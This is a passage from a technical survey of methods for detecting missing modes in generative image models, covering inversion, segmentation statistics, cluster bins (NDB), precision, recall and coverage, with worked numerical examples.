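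This check covers only common outputs. If the generator produced a large human figure once in every 1,000 images, a random sample of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$). The search might fail on those images without anyone noticing. A better check would pick out generated images that contain the rare object, if there are any, and invert those.

A generator may also fail to reproduce a photograph even though it can draw the object in it. Almost no photograph has an exact copy among a generator's outputs, so the search returns the closest image. If the generator can draw people but not this person in this position, the closest image may have nobody in it. This is because a figure drawn one step to the left adds pixel error both where the person should be and where the figure appears instead, while an empty background adds error only where the person should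 be. This also weakens the claim that generators skip objects instead of drawing them badly. Looking for malformed figures in ordinary generated scenes would test that claim more directly.

Layer inversion uses an encoder and another pretrained network, both of which Creswell and Bharath had earlier objected to. They argued that an encoder can overfit, so its faults may be mistaken for the generator's, and that any other pretrained network brings in information the GAN never learned. The check on generated images partly addresses the first concern. The second matters because the pretrained network influences which differences the search weights most heavily.

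### What a successful reconstruction proves

A good reconstruction does not show that the generator ever makes such an image, because the early layers may never produce the $r$ that the search found. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this. To show what a generator can produce, they suggest searching for $z$ itself, since any image found that way is an output of the generator.

Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) give an extreme example in *Image2StyleGAN*. They tried to reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings with a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. StyleGAN normally turns $z$ into one list of 512 numbers and feeds it to all 18 of its inputs. Searching for a single list gave poor results. When they let each input have its own list, the face generator reproduced even cars fairly well, although no one sampling from it in the normal way would expect to see a car. When they blended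 two such reconstructions, the outlines of faces appeared in the images in between.

Even a $z$ that reproduces an image perfectly shows only that the generator can produce that image. It might do so once in a billion samples, and a user would still find the mode missing. Inversion can therefore show what a missing object looks like in particular scenes, but the area statistics are better evidence of how often the generator leaves it out.

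### What the segmenter has to know

Unlike a class count, neither method needs labels for the GAN's own training images. But the segmentation network was trained on other photographs in which people had marked the objects pixel by pixel, which takes much more work than giving each image one label. People also chose the network's 336 classes in advance.

The segmenter's fixed vocabulary limits what the statistics can detect. If it has no class for a kind of object, it assigns the object's pixels to another class, and the object's absence may go unnoticed. The statistics would also miss a generator that puts the same bed in every bedroom, provided the bed had the right range of sizes. A GAN trained on microscope images of cells needs a different segmenter, which may not exist. Layer inversion is less restricted because a person can compare a photograph with its reconstruction without a list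 of classes, but it requires human inspection and the generator's weights.

Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that methods of this kind need access to the model or its training data, which the makers of the image generator Midjourney do not provide. The area statistics don't require the model, but they do require a reference sample to establish how many people a set of church pictures should contain.

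A segmenter may also make more errors on generated images than on real ones. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the area of real people but only 60% of the area of generated people, which are slightly distorted. Even if people filled the right area in the generated images, the measured area would be a third too low. The control with two real samples cannot detect this, because it uses only real photographs. The annotators that Santurkar and colleagues used had the same weakness.

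*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used a generative model to paint objects into real street scenes and found that several newer detectors overlooked some of them. Whether a detector missed an object depended more on where it was than on what it was. A generator that put cars in odd places could therefore appear to draw too few cars. To rule this out, people would have to mark the objects in a sample of generated images by hand.

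### Open vocabularies

Recent recognizers can look for any object described by a word or phrase, instead of only those on a fixed list. Many build on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which gives an image and a piece of text similar vectors if they match. Users don't need to train a new segmenter for each new object, but someone still has to supply the words.

Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, took their list of attributes from the reference sample by running a captioning network on the training images and keeping the attributes most frequent in its captions. They then used CLIP to score how strongly each attribute appears in every real and generated image, and compared the two distributions of scores. They also compared pairs of attributes, because a generator can get each one right but combine them wrongly.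 In a test with real photographs, they kept the numbers of men, women and people with glasses constant but moved all the glasses from men to women. The average divergence for single attributes stayed at about 1.5, while the divergence for the pair "men" and "eyeglasses" rose from 5.68 to 251.

The choice of words can distort the result. Kim and colleagues measure each attribute relative to the average of all the attributes on the list. If the list contains only "beard" and "glasses", their average lies halfway between them, so the two attributes point in opposite directions. An image that scores high for a beard must then score equally low for glasses, even if the man in it has both. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) proved this in *RA-ClipScore* and found that removing one attribute from a longer list can also change the scores drastically.

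They avoid the problem by comparing each attribute only with its own absence, using the phrases "This is a photo of" and "This is a photo without". CLIP handles negation poorly, but they argue that the method needs only a meaningful difference between the two phrases. On celebrity faces with known labels, the new score identified attributes with 79.75% accuracy, barely above the simplest CLIP score's 79.44%. Open vocabularies therefore seem to gain flexibility but lose some reliability.

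Lu and colleagues also score small patches of each image, which shows where an object tends to appear. BigGAN repeatedly generated electric guitars at an angle of about 45 degrees, while real photographs showed them in more varied positions. Counting guitars would not detect this within-mode collapse. The word list was still fixed, using the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for objects and 20 attributes based on CelebA's labels for faces.

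*Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, to check whether every object named in a prompt appears in the image. The prompt supplies the list of objects to look for. A GAN that makes bedrooms from random numbers has no prompt, so the method does not help decide what its bedrooms should contain.

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used a learned dictionary instead of a word list. They extracted features from each image with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and used a second network to rewrite each feature vector as a combination of a few of the dictionary's 32,000 items. Many of these items correspond to recognizable concepts. They then had four text-to-image models generate images from the captions of 10,000 web photographs,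 and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the real and generated images.

The models were not GANs, but the gaps were similar to those in the church scenes. The concepts that were too weak in the generated images included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, and one model, Kandinsky, left out pans that the other three drew. Rare concepts tended to show the largest discrepancies. The score for concept $k$ is

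$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{average strength in generated images} - \text{average strength in real images}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.1 marks a concept as suppressed. Since strengths cannot be negative, a concept that is completely missing reaches this threshold only if its average strength over all the real images is above $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Taken literally, the rule can therefore overlook a rare concept that a model never draws, much as the FSD can overlook the clock.

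This approach needs no human labels or word list, but people still have to look at example images to work out what each concept means. It also depends on what DINOv2 represents. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss concepts its networks represent poorly, and users can't add such a concept by typing its name.

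## Clusters in place of classes: the number of statistically different bins

A clustering algorithm can sort photographs into groups of similar images without labels or a list of words. In *On GANs and GMMs*, Richardson and Weiss (2018) used these groups in place of classes. If a generator has learned the distribution of its training data, each group should contain about the same share of the generated images as of the real ones, whatever the images in the group have in common.

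### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Treat each training image as a list of pixel values and run k-means, an algorithm that looks for $K$ centres, each of which is the average of the images closest to it.
2. Assign every training image to its nearest centre. Images with the same centre form a bin.
3. Generate new images and assign each one to its nearest centre.
4. In each bin, test whether the shares of real and generated images differ by more than chance would explain.
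5. Count the bins that differ.

The result is the number of statistically different bins, or NDB, which Richardson and Weiss divide by $K$. Clustering ensures that every bin contains real images. If the bins were boxes in a regular grid, almost all of them would be empty, because images have thousands of pixel values.

Step 4 uses a standard test for comparing two proportions. If a bin holds a share $p_r$ of the $N_r$ real images, a share $p_g$ of the $N_g$ generated images and a share $P$ of both sets combined, then

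$$z = \frac{p_r - p_g}{\sqrt{P(1-P)\left(\frac{1}{N_r}+\frac{1}{N_g}\right)}}$$

At the 5% significance level, the bin counts as different if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose a bin holds 200 of 20,000 real images and 140 of 20,000 generated ones. The shares are 1% and 0.7%, $P$ is 0.85% and $z$ is about 3.3, so the bin counts as different. If each sample had 2,000 images and the shares stayed the same, the bin would hold 20 real images and 14 generated ones, $z$ would be only about 1.0, and the bin would not count as different.

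### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Even a perfect generator usually scores above zero. With 100 bins and a 5% significance level, about five bins will differ by chance, and a score from one to nine would be unremarkable. *GANSynth* (Engel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) used 50 bins to test generators of musical notes. The score expected by chance was 2.5, and the real recordings scored 2.2.

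The score also depends on the sample size. Suppose real images fall equally into 100 bins, and a generator puts 0.7% of its images in each of 50 bins and 1.3% in each of the other 50. With 20,000 images from each source, about 85 bins would be statistically different. With 2,000, only about 16 would. With two million, almost every bin would be, even if each share were off by only a twentieth of its true value.

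Using more bins makes each test weaker, because each bin holds fewer images. With 20,000 images from each source, an average bin holds 200 real images if there are 100 bins, and 67 if there are 300. The generator has to fall about 19% short of the real count for the bin to count as different in the first case, and about 31% short in the second. Dividing the score by $K$ does not correct for this.

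Published scores come from different set-ups. *Mini-batch graphs for robust image classification* (Mondal, Jain and Siddiqi, 2021) tracked NDB during training with 20,480 real images and 5,120 generated ones. At those sizes, the bin with shares of 1% and 0.7% would have a $z$ of about 2.0, right at the threshold. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an NDB of 49.6 for DCGAN's aeroplanes on CIFAR-10, while *DivCo* (2021), which used 50 bins, reports 17.9. Mao and colleagues must have used more than 50 bins, because they report a score of 54.4 for DCGAN's horses.

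Comparisons within one set-up are more useful. Mao and colleagues calculated NDB separately for each class, which makes the test suitable for generators that take the class as an input, for which counting classes is uninformative. They changed DCGAN's training to reward it for turning different random numbers into different images. The score fell, which is an improvement, for eight of the ten classes, most clearly for dogs, from 50.4 to 33.8. The fall for aeroplanes, from 49.6 to 46.6, may be chance because the standard deviation was 7.4.

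NDB also doesn't measure how large the differences are. An empty bin counts the same as one that is 25% short or one with too many images. Richardson and Weiss's software therefore also calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, which grows with the differences and needs no significance level. They suggest it as an alternative when the samples are large.

### Gaussian mixtures compared with GANs

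Richardson and Weiss wanted to know whether GANs learn the distribution of images better than a much simpler model, the Gaussian mixture. This is the kind of model that produces the ring and grid datasets, but here they fitted it to photographs. A full covariance matrix for 64-by-64 colour images would have about 75 million free parameters, so they gave each Gaussian only a few directions in which to vary. An image from one of these Gaussians is

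$$x = Az + \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is an average image, the columns of $A$ are the directions of variation, $z$ is a short list of random numbers and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model for faces had 1,000 Gaussians with ten directions each. Its training maximizes the likelihood of the training images and involves no discriminator.

They compared models on CelebA, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 20,000 images from each model and 100, 200 or 300 bins. The table gives the share of bins that differed on CelebA. It also gives their measure of sharpness, which compares the fine detail in an image with its overall variation and is higher for sharper images.

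| Source of images | 100 bins | 200 bins | 300 bins | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −3.4 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −5.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −3.9 |
| DCGAN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | – |
| WGAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | – |
| BEGAN | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | – |
| Mixture, with detail added by a GAN | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | −3.5 |
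| Mixture, trained with a discriminator | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −3.8 |

The real photographs in the first row came from the test set and scored above the expected 0.05, possibly because CelebA's test photographs show different people from its training photographs. A score of about 0.1 is therefore a more realistic target for a generator.

The Gaussian mixture came closest to this target, although its faces were much blurrier than WGAN-GP's. Richardson and Weiss conclude that mixtures capture the full distribution and GANs do not. Their evidence is strongest for faces. On MNIST with 100 bins, the mixture scored 0.14 and WGAN 0.16, a difference of only two bins. On SVHN, the mixture scored between 0.23 and 0.32, far better than the two GANs (0.74 to 0.87) but far worse than a sample of training images (0.03).

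Large differences in score hold across different numbers of bins, but small ones do not. DCGAN, for example, beats WGAN on faces with 100 bins and loses to it with 200 or 300. "On GANs and GMMs" nevertheless describes the scores as consistent.

In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews of the paper, a reviewer asked whether the test favours the mixture. The mixture is trained directly on pixel values, and the test uses distances between them. The mixture's training even starts from a k-means clustering of the images, the same method that defines the bins. However, Richardson and Weiss report that mixtures with other starting points scored only slightly worse, and still better than most of the GANs. A variational autoencoder also learns to reproduce pixel values, but it did about as badly as WGAN, so training on pixels is not enough for a good score.

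The last row of the table helps explain why the GANs scored worse. Richardson and Weiss replaced WGAN-GP's generator with a Gaussian mixture but kept the discriminator and training procedure. The mixture's images became sharp, but with 100 and 200 bins its scores rose most of the way to WGAN-GP's. This suggests that adversarial training causes much of the distortion, whatever the generator's design. The comparison is inexact because this mixture had 500 Gaussians instead of 1,000.

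They also tried to sharpen the original mixture's faces with pix2pix, a GAN that turns one image into another. They report that it added detail without changing the overall structure of the faces, yet the share of differing bins rose to about a third. If they are right about the structure, the score can rise without any loss of variety, perhaps because pix2pix slightly changes colours or contrast. Blur probably has little effect on the score. Each centre is a blurry average of many photographs, so blurring a face rarely changes which centre is nearest.

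### How the distance defines the modes

For faces and digits, the test needs no labels, human inspection, list of modes or pretrained network. It does need a reference sample, and the user has to choose the number of bins and the measure of distance. Richardson and Weiss report that a different clustering algorithm gave similar results, but they kept the same measure of distance.

The test needed an adjustment even on CelebA. Background colours vary so much in that dataset that each pixel value was divided by that pixel's standard deviation across the dataset before the test was run. Without this step, the bins might have separated photographs by background instead of by face.

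With the adjustment, the bins corresponded to combinations of features such as glasses, hats, hairstyle, pose, skin shade and image contrast. Richardson and Weiss argue that a good generator should match all of these, including those that a network trained to recognize objects would ignore. This is reasonable, but it means a bin can be statistically different even when no kind of face is missing. For example, a generator that made every kind of face with slightly too much contrast could score poorly.

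*Hierarchical Modes Exploring in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) says that the index numbers of the differing bins identify which mode has collapsed. A person still has to look at the images in a bin to learn what its number represents. Richardson and Weiss did this for BEGAN and showed sample images from three bins it overfilled and three it underfilled.

Pixel distance is less reliable for unaligned photographs, as Arora and Zhang found when they looked for duplicates. For example, a dog and a horse against the same grass may share a bin. Richardson and Weiss tracked NDB during WGAN-GP training on CIFAR-10 and found that it improved along with the Inception Score until near the end. This is weak evidence that the bins are meaningful, because almost any measure should improve while a GAN is learning to make recognizable images.

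Other researchers have therefore changed what they cluster. Engel and colleagues used spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, instead of raw sound waves. Their GANs scored between 29.3 and 43.0 out of 50. WaveNet, a network that generates sound one point at a time, had the worst score, 45.9, although listeners preferred its notes to those of five of the seven GANs. Engel and colleagues explain that WaveNet tended to produce the same type of oscillation whenever it played a given pitch. Clustering detected this lack of variety, which listeners could not have noticed by rating the sound quality of individual notes.

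*DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020) calculated NDB from the features of a trained classifier. This may group sounds more meaningfully, but it brings back the pretrained network that Richardson and Weiss had avoided, along with the labels it was trained on.

Clusters can also serve as modes when the data has no obvious classes. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) sorts recordings of household appliances' electricity use into six patterns per appliance and reports the share of patterns each generator reaches. The averages range from 0.03 to 0.61. The paper's own model scores best, but it uses clustering in its design, so the reviewer's question about Gaussian mixtures applies here too.

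### What a bin can hide

The number of bins determines how small a missing mode the test can detect. Suppose 20 of 20,000 photographs show people in helmets, and the generator never produces a helmet. If the helmet photographs have a bin to themselves, $z$ is about 4.5 and the bin is counted as statistically different. If they share a bin with 180 other photographs, about 180 generated images will fall in that bin instead of 200, so $z$ is about 1.0 and the test doesn't detect the loss. Using more bins might separate the helmets, but each bin would then hold fewer images, which would make smaller shortfalls elsewhere harder to detect.

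As with planted modes, loss of variety inside a bin does not affect the score, so a generator could score close to zero with only one stored image per bin. The test also assigns an image that resembles nothing in the training data to the bin with the nearest centre, so noise can fill a bin that should contain faces.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) showed in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* that the bin test cannot detect memorization either. They took 2,000 training points from two interlocking crescents and used a simple model that picks a training point at random and adds Gaussian noise. With very little noise, the model repeats its training data, yet the bin test gave practically the same result as it did with the best amount of noise.

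Meehan and colleagues also proposed a version of NDB that compares generated images with held-out real ones and counts overfilled and underfilled bins separately. They wanted at least 20 images per bin to keep the statistics reliable. This severely limited their test of BigGAN on three ImageNet classes (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners). Each class had only 50 held-out photographs, so they could use just three bins per class, based on Inception features.

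With so few bins, BigGAN's images seemed fairly evenly distributed in all three classes. Lowering the truncation threshold, which reduces variety, made the imbalance noticeably worse in only one class. But when Ravuri and Vinyals lowered the threshold for the related BigGAN-deep, its images became almost useless for training a classifier. Most of the variety that truncation removes may therefore lie within such broad bins.

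## Recall and coverage: nearest neighbours in place of classes

A test that counts images by cluster can miss a gap inside a cluster, because it treats all the images there alike. Recall and coverage instead define a small neighbourhood around each image and measure the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Both measures came from attempts to score realism and variety separately.

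### From one score to two

Sajjadi and colleagues, whose two MNIST generators had similar FIDs and opposite faults, proposed replacing the single score with two, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the generator's output that could have come from the real data. Recall is the share of the real data that the generator could have produced. If the real data are half cats and half dogs, a generator that makes only perfect cats has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. A generator that makes equal numbers of cats, dogs and unrecognizable blobs has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1.

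It is less clear how to score a generator that makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. It makes too few dogs, which is a loss of recall, but it also makes too many cats, which is a loss of precision. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore use a curve. If $P$ is the real distribution and $Q$ the generated one, $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if both contain a common part $\mu$ such that

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

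Here $\nu_P$ is what the generator misses and $\nu_Q$ is what it makes in excess. If $\mu$ is the real mixture of half cats and half dogs, recall is 1. Only the generator's dogs and an equal number of its cats match this mixture, so precision is 0.2. If $\mu$ is the generator's 90:10 mixture, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56. Other choices of $\mu$ give points in between, such as 0.6 for both precision and recall. The curve shows that dogs are under-represented, even though the generator makes some.

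To estimate the curve, one passes real and generated images through Inception, sorts them together into 20 clusters with k-means, and compares the two sets' shares of each cluster. Sajjadi and colleagues tested this with real photographs from CIFAR-10, using five classes as the reference. A set with only four of those classes and a set with a sixth class added had similar FIDs, but their curves differed because the missing class lowered recall and the extra class lowered precision.

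The method can also detect differences within a class. Two GANs trained on MNIST had collapsed to the digit 1, so a digit classifier gave the same result for both. One generated only upright 1s, while the other, which also generated some tilted ones, had slightly higher recall.

### Balls around images

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that the cluster-based method misjudges generators whose images crowd together. They truncated a StyleGAN trained on faces by moving its inputs towards their average. As they removed the truncation, the faces got worse, but their precision under the cluster-based method rose. They suspect that the crowded images had formed clusters that contained no real images.

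Their own version of recall uses no clusters. It draws a ball around each generated image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other generated images. A real image counts if it lies inside at least one ball. With $N$ real images $r_i$, generated images $g_j$ and radii $d_k$,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\,i : \lVert r_i - g_j \rVert \le d_k(g_j) \text{ for some } j\,\big\}$$

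Precision swaps the two sets, so it is the share of generated images that lie inside a ball around a real one. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 images of each kind, $k = 3$ and features from VGG-16, another classifier trained on ImageNet. These scores correspond to the two ends of the earlier curve. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) notes this limitation in several well-known metrics. The generator that makes 10% dogs could therefore have perfect recall.

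Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, drew the balls around the real images instead. Their score, coverage, is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\,i : \lVert g_j - r_i \rVert \le d_k(r_i) \text{ for some } j\,\big\}$$

The radius $d_k(r_i)$ is now the distance from a real image to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour.

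As an example, suppose the real points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which form two clusters on a line, and $k = 1$. The table gives both scores for three sets of generated points.

| Generated points | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 1.9, 2.1, 7 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 1.9, 2.1, 11 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

In the first row, the generator misses the second cluster, and recall and coverage are both 3/6. In the second row, a stray sample at 7 replaces the one at 1.5. The stray sample's nearest generated neighbour is at 2.1, so its ball has a radius of 4.9 and stretches from 2.1 to 11.9. The real points 10 and 11 fall inside this ball, so recall rises to 5/6 although the generator still makes nothing in the second cluster. Coverage stays at 3/6 because the balls around the real points 10, 11 and 12 each have a radius of 1, and none of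 them reaches 7.

In the third row, the stray sample is at 11, inside all three of those balls. Both scores are perfect, even though the generator puts only one sixth of its points in a cluster that holds half of the data.

### Reducing a generator's variety on purpose

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested recall on a real generator, StyleGAN, by using truncation to reduce its variety by a known amount. At the strongest setting, where every input was the average one, StyleGAN had zero recall and high precision. Recall rose as they restored the variety. High precision therefore does not show that a generator has avoided collapse. A nearly collapsed generator in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) had a recall of 0.00 and a coverage of 0.01 with CLIP features, but its precision was high with DINOv2 features.

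Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared four StyleGAN set-ups. Two of them had similar FID scores, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made faces that were almost all distorted. Precision and recall distinguished the two. Recall was high for the distorted faces, so a generator can score well on recall by reaching parts of the data where its images are poor.

They then calculated recall for single ImageNet classes with BigGAN. It was very low for lemons and broccoli, although FID was good for both. Images in these classes vary little, so a generator can miss much of their variety (within-mode collapse) without moving far from the real distribution.

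In another experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random part of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, so the generator made one face far too often. Recall still rose slightly, because the remaining faces were as widely spread as before but there were fewer of them, so the distances between neighbours grew and the balls became larger. The researchers conclude that recall is not enough to judge a distribution because it "only measures the extent".

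### Outliers and shrinking modes

Naeem and colleagues first checked how a perfect generator would score by drawing the "real" and "generated" points from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. Recall was only 0.67, while coverage was 0.97.

The value for coverage can be calculated in advance. Take one real image and rank all the other images, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball contains no generated image only if the $k$ nearest images are all real. With a perfect generator and large samples of equal size, each of those images is real with probability 1/2, so expected coverage is

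$$1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

This is about 0.97 for $k = 5$, which Naeem and colleagues recommend with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. It does not depend on the data or the feature extractor. With $k = 1$ it is only 1/2, so the coverage of 3/6 in the six-point example would not be evidence of a gap unless we already knew about the second cluster.

Recall has no such formula, because its value for a perfect generator depends on the data. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described StyleGAN's recall without truncation as roughly the share of the training set StyleGAN can reproduce. If a perfect generator can score 0.67, that reading is too strong, and we cannot tell how much of the gap between R3GAN's recall of 0.49 on faces and the maximum of 1 is due to missing variety.

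Naeem and colleagues next tested the effect of outliers. They moved the generated Gaussian away from the real one and added a single stray generated point on the opposite side. The ball around this point extended across the real data, and recall rose as the two distributions moved apart. The stray point hardly affected coverage.

They found the same weakness with StyleGAN's images of faces and bedrooms. They set aside the roughly one in eleven images farthest from their neighbours, many of which were distorted, then gradually added them back. Recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. Some of the outliers may have been good images of unusual things, which ought to raise recall. But if many were, more real images should have had a generated image nearby, and coverage should have risen more.

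To test whether the metrics detect missing modes, they used a mixture of ten Gaussians and removed nine of them in two ways. When they removed the modes one at a time, recall and coverage both fell gradually. When they instead moved samples from all nine modes into the tenth at the same time, coverage still fell gradually, but recall did not change until the tenth mode held 90% of the samples. They obtained a similar result with MNIST by raising the share of zeros.

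Whether this is a fault in recall depends on what one wants to measure. None of the nine modes is missing until the very end, only under-represented, and recall is a measure of extent. Coverage responds because a ball is more likely to be empty when there are fewer generated images around. If a generator makes a well-separated mode at a fraction $\rho$ of its proper rate, the same ranking argument gives an expected coverage within that mode of

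$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^k$$

With $k = 5$, this is 0.97 at the proper rate, 0.87 at half the rate and 0.38 at a tenth. Coverage falls sharply when a mode has almost disappeared but only slightly when it is half as common as it should be. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) try to fix this by counting the generated images in each ball, up to $k$, instead of only checking whether there are any.

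### The labels inside the feature extractor

Sajjadi and colleagues stress that their method, unlike the Inception Score, needs no labelled data. Neither the images under test nor the reference sample needs labels, and the same is true for improved recall and coverage. But all these scores depend on distances between feature vectors, and VGG-16, like Inception, learned its features from ImageNet's labels. The VGG-16 features come from the last layer before the class scores.

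Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, investigated how much of this labelling remains in the features. Inception's feature vector is only one layer away from its class scores, so it can omit anything that does not help to recognize an ImageNet class. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. They mapped which parts of generated portraits most influenced FID and found that these were mostly outside the face, on objects such as bow ties and seat belts.

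They then exploited this by selecting images from a StyleGAN2 trained on faces so that Inception's top predictions had the same frequencies as for real photographs, with as many "seat belts" and "bow ties". FID fell by 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70. With features from CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet classes, the distance fell by less than 1%, so the faces had probably not improved. They tested FID, not recall or coverage, but recall computed from Inception features depends on distances in the same space, where two portraits can be far apart because of their ties.

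Naeem and colleagues tested a VGG-16 with random weights as the feature extractor for spectrograms of spoken digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. The generator's recall rose from 0.029 with ImageNet-trained features to 0.572 with random ones, and its coverage rose from 0.020 to 0.653. The researchers consider the higher values more sensible because the generated recordings covered a variety of digits. Nobody knows the correct values, so the experiment is better evidence against the ImageNet features than for the random ones. On StyleGAN's faces, the random features showed the same trend under truncation as the trained ones.

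DINOv2 is a more common way to avoid labels. It learned by matching the features of two views of the same image, which requires no labels. Its developers chose the 142 million training images, many of them from existing datasets for tasks such as classification and segmentation. People's decisions about what is worth photographing and classifying therefore still affect the features, though less directly than labels would.

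### Checking the features against people

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared nine feature extractors with human judgement. They took 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms or faces, and recruited 1,036 people, at least 25 for each generator. Each person practised on 40 images and then judged, one at a time, whether 200 more were real or generated. Half were real. The researchers measured realism by the share of images people misjudged, which would be 50% if the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones.

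FID often did not match people's judgements. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 2.91 and LDM, a diffusion model, had 4.29, which makes the GAN look better. But people misjudged 15% of the images in the StyleGAN-XL test and 31% in the LDM test. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common scores that Stein and colleagues calculated from Inception features agreed strongly with people's judgements. The same Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features did, and it ranked LDM well ahead of StyleGAN-XL. Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all such scores, but *The FID Lottery* (2026), which uses DINOv2 for a Fréchet distance, still calculates recall and coverage with Inception.

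ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more images and more classes than Inception, had similar blind spots, so additional labels did not solve the problem. Stein and colleagues' comparison still relied on human input. They chose the versions of their networks by how well the features predicted ImageNet labels, and chose DINOv2 partly because its results agreed with the judgements of the 1,036 participants.

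The participants judged only realism, so their agreement with DINOv2 does not show that its features are good at finding missing modes. To test this, Stein and colleagues compared two versions of DiT, another diffusion model. One used stronger guidance, which makes images more typical of their class. Its images were more realistic but visibly less varied. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. With DINOv2 features, the average score for 100 images of one class fell from 14.2 to 5.6 under the stronger guidance.

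Recall also fell, from 0.84 to 0.60, but coverage rose from 0.94 to 0.95. The balls may have been too large to show the loss. With 10,000 real images from 1,000 classes, each class has only about ten images, so a ball that reaches the fifth nearest neighbour can take in half of the class. A few typical generated images could then cover nearly all of it. Coverage is more robust to outliers than recall, but here it failed to detect a large loss of variety that recall detected.

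Stein and colleagues object more generally that recall and coverage do not measure only variety. With good feature extractors, both scores tended to be higher for generators that people found more realistic. This correlation is weaker evidence than the DiT experiment, because a better generator may well be both more realistic and more varied.

The values also depend on the set-up. Stein and colleagues report a recall of 0.39 for BigGAN on ImageNet, while *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) reports 0.17 with more images, a larger version of DINOv2, and three neighbours instead of five.

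### Modes that the features do not separate

Recall and coverage cannot detect a difference that the feature extractor does not capture. Suppose a training set contains Labradors and golden retrievers, and the extractor produces the same distribution of vectors for both breeds. An otherwise perfect generator that replaced every Labrador with a golden retriever would leave the overall distribution of vectors unchanged. Its expected recall and coverage would therefore match those of a perfect generator, no matter how many images were used.

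In a less extreme case from the DiT experiment, Stein and colleagues repeated the Vendi calculation with features from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The effective number of distinct images per class was 1.08 with weak guidance and 1.07 with strong guidance, so the measured loss of variety almost vanished. Even for real photographs, the number was only 1.10.

Partial separation may not be enough either. Coverage falls only if a real Labrador's $k$ nearest real neighbours are all closer to it than any generated golden retriever. With $k = 5$, this is unlikely if the reference sample has fewer than six Labradors, because each Labrador's five nearest neighbours then include another kind of dog. In a sample of 10,000 images, this affects modes with a share below about 0.06%.

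A larger missing mode can leave balls empty and still be hard to find. If 20 of the 10,000 real images show Labradors and the generator makes none, coverage falls by only about 0.002. One could go back to human inspection and look for a pattern among the real images whose balls are empty. But about 3% of balls are empty even with a perfect generator, so the 20 Labradors would be mixed in with roughly 300 other images.

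## Removing modes on purpose: how far coverage scores can be trusted

Nobody knows the correct recall or coverage for a generator of photographs, so researchers test these scores on data whose modes they know. They remove some modes from a copy of the data, score the copy as if a generator had made it, and check whether the score falls as it should. This test requires a list of modes, although computing recall and coverage does not.

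Most of these tests use the overlap between the real and generated distributions as the correct answer. If mode $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the real data and $q_i$ of the generated data, the overlap is $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$. Suppose ten modes are equally common in the real data, and a generator produces nine of them half as often as it should and makes up the difference with extra images from the tenth. The overlap is 0.55. Coverage with five neighbours would be about 0.88, because most balls in the under-represented modes still contain at least one generated image.

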